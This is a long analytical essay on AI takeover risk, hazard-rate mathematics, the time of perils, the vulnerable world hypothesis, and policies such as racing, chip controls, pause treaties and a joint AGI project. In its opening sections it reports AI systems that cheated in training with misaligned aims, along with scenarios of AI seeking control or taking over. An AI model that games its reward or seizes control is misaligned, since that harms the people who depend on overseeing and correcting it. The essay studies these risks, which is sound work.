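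Christiano told his audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that these numbers are personal opinion and that no model supports them. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. In mid-November, he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He had seen new evidence of faster progress in the meantime, but an estimate that can change this much in two months is imprecise.

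In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano describes the harm from the incidents so far as very small in scale, but worries about what similar behaviour would do in much more powerful systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees but lists several ways such an episode might end well. An AI might get the high score it was after and lose interest in further control. It might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice the problem in time to fix it.

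*AGI and Lock-in* assumes, among other things, that alignment has been solved, and this evidence shows that developers have not yet solved it. It is much weaker evidence about whether a dominant institution could solve alignment given centuries and no competitors. It is also not good evidence about whether the values of loyal systems would drift over hundreds of years because, as Christiano explains the cheating, training gave these systems the wrong aims from the start.

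A few years of perfect behaviour would not show that control could be kept for centuries. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million years of operation, testers would need about three million years without a failure. They could run three million copies for one year, but the copies might all share a fault that the test never triggered. The test situations would also have to resemble those the system would meet in the distant future, and nobody can know what those will be.

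Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit. A lasting order would also depend on AI reviewing AI. If the reviewers were trained with the same methods as the systems they reviewed, they might miss the same problems.

### Persistence without complete lock-in

A group could have a lasting influence on the future without controlling it completely. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* discusses events that could easily have gone differently and whose effects last for a substantial part of civilisation's lifetime. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot.

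Some of his mechanisms, including AI-run institutions and immortality, give people more control over the future. If Stalin could have made digital copies of himself in the 1950s, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with them. Rulers might also design new beings, including most of the AI population, to support the regime, and would then have little need to spy on them. People could also alter their own minds, so that a religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt.

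Besides technological maturity and world government, MacAskill considers another mechanism that reduces disruption, a lasting advantage for defenders, which could let several powers keep what they had indefinitely. If star systems were this easy to defend, how they were first divided might largely determine who held power for the rest of history.

A permanent order could therefore have more than one ruler. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and police AI to obey a treaty, with each side able to check the other's systems. This might suit a leading country that could not safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals, but nobody can yet inspect an AI well enough to verify that it would obey the treaty.

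The order could also become permanent gradually. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Ten such periods would last just over 10,000 years. But if the government had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. To keep power indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the risk in each period as well as making the periods longer.

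MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He therefore thinks that events this century will settle a substantial part of how well the future goes, but not most of it. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. He bases the estimate on judgement rather than a model.

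Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. An event that was certain to happen and changed the odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other, would reduce the variance by a third. So would a one-in-three chance of an event that settled the outcome completely, with no change otherwise. MacAskill's figure of a one-third reduction is compatible with either partial influence that is certain or full lock-in that probably won't happen, so it doesn't show how likely anyone is to gain permanent control.

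Even if humans went extinct, our part of the universe might not stay empty. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens roughly an even chance of settling the region. On those figures, the chance that it would stay empty is at most about a quarter.

His example of partial persistence is the United States Constitution, which has preserved some of the founders' liberal values for more than two centuries in modified but recognisable form. If America won the race and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders might influence the very distant future. But the Constitution also protected slavery, which Americans could abolish in 1865 only because the founders had not locked everything in.

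## When deferring disaster becomes lasting safety

Even an order that lasted for centuries would face some chance of catastrophe every year. That yearly chance, given that no catastrophe has happened yet, is called the hazard rate. Even a low rate can doom humanity eventually if it never falls. But if the rate falls fast enough, humanity can have a good chance of an unlimited future even when the rate starts high.

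### How fast the yearly risk has to fall

If h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second and so on, then

chance of surviving n years = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

When the yearly risks are small, the product of the yearly chances of survival is close to e raised to the power of minus the sum of the risks. So, as long as no single year brings certain catastrophe, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls this total "cumulative risk". The total can be infinite even if the risk keeps falling, because some endless series of shrinking numbers still add up to infinity.

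The table compares three risks that all start at 1 per cent a year.

| Chance of surviving | Risk stays at 1% | Risk falls in proportion to 1/t | Risk falls by 2% of itself each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 37% | 50% | 65% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 9% | 61% |
| 10,000 years | Practically zero | 1% | 61% |
| For ever | Zero | Zero | 61% |

In the 1/t column, the count starts at t = 100, so the first year's risk is 1 per cent. The risk halves within a century and is down to 0.1 per cent after 900 years, but the chance of having survived still falls towards zero, because it halves each time t doubles. In the last column, the yearly risks add up to 0.01 / 0.02, or 0.5, so the chance of surviving for ever is e^−0.5, or about 61 per cent. If the risk fell by only 1 per cent of its current value each year, the total would be 1 and the chance of surviving for ever would be 37 per cent.

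For most purposes, lasting safety means a risk that falls quickly to a very low level and stays there; nobody needs a guarantee that humanity will survive for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. A constant risk of that size would eventually be fatal, but humanity would still have about a 99 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

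Nobody knows the true hazard rate, and averaging the possible rates gives the wrong chance of long-run survival. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be a constant 1 per cent a year or zero. The chance of surviving for ever is then 50 per cent, whereas a constant risk at the average rate of 0.5 per cent a year would make catastrophe certain eventually.

The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related argument about superintelligence, which it treats as a one-time risk rather than one that recurs every year. If superintelligence is impossible, or if people survive its arrival, it won't kill them. A 20 per cent risk would therefore leave an 80 per cent chance of survival, however long the future lasts. The argument is most plausible if the first superintelligence prevents anyone from building a dangerous one later. Otherwise, each new superintelligence may bring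 another risk of extinction.

### What bought time is worth

Suppose that each year there is a chance p that people find a lasting solution, such as a reliable way to control AI and prevent its misuse, and a chance h of catastrophe. Years in which neither happens leave everything as it was, so only the ratio between the two matters:

chance that safety comes first = p / (p + h)

Let h be the annual chance of catastrophe and p the annual chance of reaching lasting safety. If both are 1 per cent, the chance of reaching safety before a catastrophe is 50 per cent. Cutting h to 0.1 per cent raises that chance to 91 per cent. Researchers could achieve the same by raising p to 10 per cent and leaving h at 1 per cent. But if p is zero, lasting safety never comes, and cutting h from 1 to 0.1 per cent only lengthens the average wait for catastrophe from 100 years to 1,000.

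Those extra years could still be valuable. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, another forum post, argues that a doomed civilisation with very advanced technology might create an enormous amount of welfare before it ended.

The 91 per cent figure holds only if h stays low until someone finds the solution. If a treaty cut h to 0.1 per cent for only ten years, after which it went back to 1 per cent, the chance of safety would rise from 50 per cent to about 54. If the treaty also stopped all work on the solution for those ten years, the chance would drop slightly, from 50 per cent to 49.5, so a pause is useful mainly for what people find during it.

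Delaying superintelligence also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, writes that a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce most other risks, including those from engineered organisms. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise. Roughly, if the other risks amount to 0.1 per cent a year, a year's delay lowers the total risk when that year's research cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. He also warns that war could make AI more dangerous, as could a "hardware overhang", a stock of chips that developers could suddenly put to use.

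### The time of perils

Many people who think the risk is high today expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that civilisations on many planets discover science, and with it the means to destroy themselves. Some limit what anyone may do and survive this "time of perils", and the others die. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries.

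Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high every century, humanity would have only a 16 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years, so anyone who shares his estimate and hopes for a long future has to expect humanity to reach existential security. Low risk alone wouldn't make the future good, so MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, aims for "viatopia", probably a society with very low existential risk in which people hold many different moral views, make major decisions thoughtfully and still have many possible futures open.

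There are three common reasons for expecting the risk to fall. People may settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. They may develop better defences, such as faster vaccines and ways to detect new diseases early. Or they may become wiser and build institutions that take the distant future seriously.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that these reasons are strong enough. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) is mainly about the value of reducing existential risk. If humanity faces the same risk r in every century, it can expect (1 − r) / r more centuries, which is four if r is 20 per cent and 999 if r is 0.1 per cent. A project that cut this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth only a tenth of a century, whatever r is. So people who think existential risk is high and that such projects have astronomical value must also expect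 later centuries to be much safer.

Thorstad then works out how much safety the pessimists need. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during the time of perils, and a project cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01 per cent a century, the project is worth as much as 160 centuries like the present one. If the risk drops only to 1 per cent, the project is worth 1.6 centuries. If the perils last 20 centuries, the project is worth only three centuries even when the later risk is 0.01 per cent, because humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long. (Thorstad writes that a later risk of 0.1 per cent gives the figure of 160, but his own formula gives 16.) The pessimists therefore need the risk to fall soon, and by a factor of about 2,000.

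### Whether the reasons are strong enough

Settling space would help most against natural disasters, which are only a tiny part of the danger. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a few colonists on Mars would defeat an AI that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would have more warning, but we are thousands of years from building them.

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, defends wide settlement as a way to lower the risk enough. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 per cent chance of dying out in a century, and the survivors always refilled the empty ones, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. But some disasters could reach every settlement, such as a hostile AI that can build its own spaceships. If there were also a 1 per cent chance per century that such a disaster would wipe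 out all ten, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries.

Thorstad complains that advocates of wisdom give few details. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. As for unity, he argues that a large country already counts the welfare of at least a twentieth of the world's people, so a united world would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe as that country has. He says that many countries are this large, but only India and China are, though the United States comes close, with about 4 per cent.

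This seems to underrate unity, because its main benefit would be to end arms races. That could reduce the risk by much more than a factor of 20, even if nobody cared more about the future than they do now.

Other critics reply that even a modest chance that the time of perils is real is enough to make the project valuable. If there were a 10 per cent chance of the scenario in which the project is worth 160 centuries, it would still be worth at least 16 centuries. This is a good reason to work on reducing risk, but it doesn't make lasting safety likely.

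Advanced AI might end the time of perils by creating a singleton able to manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this mechanism aside in a footnote, saying that it raises too many questions for the space he has. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses it and accepts his condition that the other risks would have to stay suppressed permanently. Such a singleton would be the permanent win that Bostrom describes, with the same doubts about whether it would be benign and stay so. This is probably the only proposed mechanism that could cut the risk 2,000-fold within a century or two, and it requires people to take one of the largest risks first.

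### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In a 2019 article, Bostrom gives a reason the risk might not fall at all under anything like today's political arrangements. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mostly by luck, and a technology can't be un-invented. If one ball in 1,000 were black, the chance of drawing 1,000 balls without a black one would be 37 per cent, and for 10,000 balls it would be about 0.005 per cent.

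His main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. Suppose physicists had discovered instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and a few people in every large population would have used it.

The forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces Bostrom's formal statement of the hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world also has no reliable way to solve its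 most serious problems of cooperation between states. And people's motives vary so much that some would cause great destruction even if doing so badly harmed them.

Policing alone would have to be almost perfect. Suppose one person in 100 million wanted to use an easy nuke. That would be about 80 people worldwide, and if each had a 1 per cent chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 55 per cent. To bring the yearly chance of an explosion down to 0.1 per cent, the police would have to stop about 799 of every 800 attempts.

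Policing would not help with another of Bostrom's examples, in which technology gives states a safe way to strike first, because the danger comes from governments, much as it would if AI made a disarming attack on a nuclear power possible. Only an authority above the states could reliably restrain them. Bostrom also considers a world in which many people each do a little damage that adds up to ruin, as with a much worse version of global warming. In another, an experiment destroys everything before anyone suspects that it could.

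"Devastation" here includes events less severe than existential catastrophe. According to the summary *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, Bostrom applies the term to any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Civilisation might recover from such an event, perhaps several times, so a vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed, though life in it would be terrible.

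Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The remedy, strong global governance, is also dangerous. If a world authority cut the yearly risk from dangerous inventions from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total risk would rise slightly. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise some of the people it was meant to watch. Strong global governance makes humanity safer only if its institutions are very unlikely to become harmful.

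### Whether faster progress could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing down is often a mistake, even for someone who cares only about survival, although the urn makes slower progress look attractive. Aschenbrenner published the first version of their argument in *Existential risk and growth* (2020), before he wrote his essay arguing for winning the AI race. He now runs an investment firm named after that essay, so he has a financial interest in fast AI progress, but anyone can check the mathematics.

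The simplest model assumes that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If crossing a dangerous stretch of development takes 100 years, with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of surviving it is 37 per cent. At twice the speed, the crossing takes 50 years and the chance rises to 61 per cent. If no safe level of technology lies beyond the dangerous stretch, catastrophe is certain at either speed, so going faster does not change the long-run outcome. Stopping is the worst choice, because it fixes the hazard rate at its present level permanently. Even going back to the technology of 1924, when the yearly risk may have been lower, would mean living through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

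This gives no reason to believe that a safe level exists. The fuller model tries to supply one by letting society pay for safety:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, measured by how much society could consume if it ignored the danger. Society consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky processes or watching for pandemics. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the risk and halving x cuts it to a quarter. If its technology doubled, a society could therefore halve x, which would keep its consumption the same and halve its risk.

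Whether it would choose to do so depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, so a rich society gains little from another luxury and has a great deal to lose by dying. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a planner chooses the best x at every moment, and they find three outcomes:

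- If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls by a steady percentage each year, and humanity may survive for ever.
- If γ is exactly 1, it falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow.
- If γ is below 1, it levels off above zero.

When γ is above 1, the risk can rise while people are poor and fall once they are rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have proposed the same pattern for pollution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, in line with common estimates, and today's risk at 0.1 per cent a year. With these values, the risk rises for about another 25 years and then falls, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

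In this example, society eventually spends almost everything it could consume on safety. In the long run, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and consumption by only 0.8 per cent, so the share of potential output that people consume halves about every 58 years. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort, since it leaves out costs such as regulation. Even the true effort is far below what the model's planner would eventually spend.

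### When acceleration backfires

New technologies can also be dangerous mainly while people are introducing them. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, as in Russian roulette, doing the experiments sooner changes the date of a catastrophe but not its probability, and stopping altogether is the safest choice. If experiments become more dangerous when many happen at once, going faster raises the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with an exponent, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the time, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). The total stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2.

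Good policy can offset some of this, because one safety measure may protect against many experiments. For example, testing sewage for new diseases works equally well no matter how many laboratories are active, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the effect of speed on this kind of danger remains ambiguous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. It doesn't follow that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure", as 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, infers, because the safest speed could still be slower than today's. Suppose that, at today's speed, cumulative risk is 0.2 from living with dangerous technologies and 0.1 from introducing them, and that doubling the speed halves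 the first risk and doubles the second. The safest speed is then about 1.4 times today's. If the two figures are swapped, it is about 0.7 times today's, and reaching it would require slowing down.

The result also assumes that everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger depends on technology and on protective measures that improve at their own pace. Suppose the protective measures reduce the danger by a factor of t², where t is time. If technology advances as the square root of t, the yearly risk falls as 1/t^1.5, and humanity may survive. If technology advances as t^1.2, the risk falls only as 1/t^0.8, and catastrophe becomes certain. A race that speeds up AI but not the methods for controlling it could resemble the second case.

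Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 model because consumption drove the risk in it, whereas pessimists worry mostly about technology. In the 2024 model, technology raises the risk directly, which answers this objection. Thorstad also objected that the model has a single planner who makes the best choice for everyone, when safety is a global public good that each country would rather let others pay for. This objection is harder to answer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner had warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew strongly with the size of the economy and research brought rapidly diminishing returns.

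*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how much depends on the planner. In its model, transformative AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk, and faster growth raises the chance of extinction. If γ were above 1, a planner deciding whether to accept such a world would tolerate very little risk, however fast the economy grew. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society grows rich enough to save itself under the same condition, γ above 1.

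The most important objection for an AI race came from Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that fear of conquest can make countries spend on war and dangerous technology however much they consume. Two rivals could both be rich enough to want safety and still build systems that endanger them, because neither trusts the other to stop.

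## Policies for the period of rivalry

Governments have to choose policies before anyone knows whether leads in AI grow or fade. For each policy, we can ask how the rivalry would end and what would happen if the policy's supporters were wrong about how leads change.

### Racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finish, which is why nobody talks about a "GDP race". In a race for dominance, the finish is a decisive strategic advantage, which the winner uses to end the rivalry by stopping everyone else. If leads fade, no country gains that advantage, and the leading country will have refused every rule that might slow it down in exchange for only a year or so of better software.

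Leads might also grow faster than the racers expect. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, in late November 2026 he put the usual gap between America's top laboratories at a few months or less, and their usual lead over China at no more than six to 12 months. If a lead of a few months were enough for one country to dominate another, it might also be enough for one American company to dominate the rest, and perhaps the government.

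Other advocates of racing want a lead so that they can use it for safety. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that a country well ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage. For example, it could keep people involved in AI research and decline to pool its companies' chips, since pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. The rivalry would then end with a bargain. Forethought argues that superintelligence would create so much wealth that a leader should prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent of it to an 80 per cent chance of having it all.

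Anthropic has tried this on a small scale by delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. If every American company did the same, a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the national lead that Amodei describes. A government that overestimated its lead might discover the mistake halfway through the safety work, and then have to abandon either the work or the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz also objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic's effort to set a good example involves racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. He adds that a company in second place could set the same example.

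### Denial and deterrence

Chip controls are meant to preserve a lead by slowing the follower. As of November 2026, Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy with a licence. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few of them while it developed its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports.

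Denial doesn't end the rivalry unless China gives up or another policy takes over. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist, which would keep China behind without shutting it out. If chips deliver 35 per cent more computing per dollar each year, a delay of two and a half years would leave China paying about twice as much for the same computing power. About eight months of algorithmic progress would make up for that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is the lower of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use. The controls would matter more if they also limited how many chips China could get.

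Deterrence by sabotage ends when the powers replace it with a treaty. It causes needless crises if leads are not decisive, and may come too late if leads grow very quickly. It also gets harder with time, because saboteurs need large targets and, as algorithms improve, a dangerous project could fit into buildings that no spy would notice.

### When a mutual pause would hold

Opponents of a pause usually say that each state would gain by breaking it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, to work out when that is true. Each state either races or pauses. Racing is faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses and wins never loses control. The payoffs are:

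- 1 for winning safely.
- 1 − W for losing to a rival that keeps control. W is the winner's advantage, and when it is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- −C for a loss of control, which harms both states equally. C can be greater than 1, since extinction may be much worse than victory is good.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Δ is a state's lead in capability and σ is the amount of uncertainty. A state that races while the other pauses improves its relative position by 0.15.

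Take W = 1, Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1. If both states pause, the laggard has a 27 per cent chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.27 to it. If it races alone, its chance rises to 62 per cent:

value of racing alone = 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

The laggard breaks the pause when C is 2 and racing is worth 0.34, but keeps to it when C is 3 and racing is worth only 0.25. The two choices are equally good for the laggard when C is about 2.8. The frontrunner has less to gain from cheating and would keep to a mutual pause once C passed 0.4.

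When C is above 2.8, neither state gains by breaking a pause. But they could still be stuck in a race, because a frontrunner that paused alone would cut its chance of winning from 73 to 38 per cent. The frontrunner pauses regardless of what its rival does only if C is above 4.3, and the laggard then pauses too. The same formulas give the thresholds for other cases.

| Case | A mutual pause is stable when C is above | A mutual race is stable when C is below |
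|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| No lead (Δ = 0) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Large lead (Δ = 0.3) | 3.9 | Never, since the frontrunner always pauses |

Roussel and colleagues call the situation "Preemption" when only a race is stable, "Safe Harmony" when only a pause is, and "Trust" when both are. In "Subversion", which covers the last row when C is below 3.9, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The laggard has little chance of winning honestly, so it loses little by gambling. A country that builds a large lead before proposing a pause may therefore find its rival harder to persuade.

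Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their model one of the two states always builds it. A higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict and a burst of speed less useful. Even when both states pause, one of them wins, so "pausing" here means building slowly with perfect safety. The model therefore assumes that a pause ends well, although whether it would is one of the main questions about pausing.

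Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real race would unfold over time, and that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. They also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, citing the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. That evidence is rather dated, since Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

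### Why a fixed limit weakens

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge how dangerous an AI is, so most plans for a pause limit computing power. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by America and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

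Such a limit gets weaker every year. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years it has to fall to

original limit / gᵗ

just to keep out the same systems. At a threefold yearly gain, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ calculations today. With the limit fixed at 10²⁴, anyone could legally train an equivalent system after a little over six years. At the tenfold yearly gain that some researchers estimate, it would take three.

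Hidden clusters also benefit from better algorithms. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed do about 2 × 10²³ calculations a year, so they would need five years to complete a banned training run. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then two years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in about seven months. Cheaper chips would also let more people attempt such runs. If algorithmic efficiency tripled and computing per dollar rose 35 per cent every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost less than $1 million in five years.

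But the pause itself should slow research on algorithms. As Cunningham and colleagues report, the biggest improvements in algorithms seem to pay off mainly at large scale, and a pause would rule out large experiments. If the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency fell to 20 per cent, it would take about 38 years for a 10²⁷ system to fit under the limit. The ban on research could therefore extend the treaty's life more than any improvement in chip counting. It is also the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a few people with modest computers can work on algorithms. Existing AI systems could help them unless the treaty restricted that too.

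### Verification and renewal

Inspectors would need to follow chips from the factory to the data centre, check what the largest clusters were running, and look for hidden ones. They would also need to know what leading researchers were working on. Much of this is not yet possible. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

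States could start with limits that are easier to verify. Forethought suggests agreeing on how many chips or power stations each country may build in a year. One side could pledge first, and the other could check that it kept the pledge before doing the same. These limits would slow the growth of computing power but wouldn't stop better software from running on existing chips.

How good inspectors must be at verifying a pause depends on whether leads in AI grow or fade. If leads fade, a government that cheats for six months gains little, so inspectors don't have to catch it quickly. If leads grow, a pause is more necessary but also harder to verify, because six months of cheating might decide the outcome.

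The parties also have to decide how the treaty will change. Forethought wants major new agreements to expire unless the parties renew them, since nobody yet knows enough to make permanent rules. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years. Expiry seems wise for a treaty's institutions but dangerous for its limit on computing power, because a known end date gives each side a reason to prepare in secret for when the limit lapses. The parties could instead let the limit fall automatically each year, require a joint decision to raise it, and review everything else on a fixed schedule.

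The pause in MIRI's draft would last until AI development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. It has no fixed end date, so somebody would have to judge when that condition had been met. If nobody ever found a safe way to develop AI, the pause would have to last forever or fail.

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, objected similarly to the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban, warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". MIRI's proposed treaty avoids that problem by including China, but it requires the US and Chinese governments to agree. MIRI concedes that the political will does not exist, and that new methods of building AI could make the treaty less effective.

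### A joint project

States could also end the rivalry by building AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models such a project on Intelsat, the body that states founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban large training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI.

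America would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. The most important ones, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block such a decision. Half of the data centres would be in America, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that no country could take them for itself.

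Other countries could buy shares in the project. Those that merely stopped training frontier models would get access to its AI, a small stake, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade related to AI. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

The rules would make it harder for an American president to use AGI to become a dictator, but the formal checks could be weaker than they look. Companies could buy shares from the 23 per cent on general sale, but couldn't vote with them. If companies bought all of these shares and the project counted only voting shares, America would have 52 of the remaining 77, or just over two-thirds. Only the founders' separate consent would then restrain it. The kill switches would also have to work against a government whose soldiers surrounded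 half of the data centres.

Forethought lists other objections. A committee of governments may be slow and incompetent, and more members would give thieves more places to steal from. The project would also concentrate power, perhaps more dangerously than well-regulated private companies would. It would probably not include China at first, so the rivalry would continue between blocs. To keep the project well ahead, Forethought wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. If the project still lost its lead, it would have sped up the race it was meant to control.

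The founding treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's was. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But five years could be a very long time in an intelligence explosion. Forethought says elsewhere that whoever controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government, so the permanent terms could reflect whatever power America had gained by then. Forethought tentatively thinks such a project is the best feasible option, but calls the proposal a work in progress that it doesn't plan to pursue.

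### How the policies compare

The predictions in the last three columns are inferences from each position, since few of its holders have discussed all six policies.

| Policy | How the rivalry ends | If it is wrong about leads | A permanent win is possible | Winning only defers failure | Many powers can balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for dominance | The winner stops all rivals | No finish, only haste | Works if the AI stays loyal | War, lost control or new rivals | Tyranny, unless rivals unite |
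| Race, then spend the lead | The leader offers a bargain | Too little time for safety | A sensible use of a lead | The leader won't slow down | The leader keeps its power |
| Deny chips | It needs another policy | The follower finds substitutes | Protects the likely winner | Buys a few years | Weakens a useful counterweight |
| Deter by sabotage | A treaty replaces it | Needless crises, or action too late | Holds back the best winner | Buys time but risks war | Keeps the powers level |
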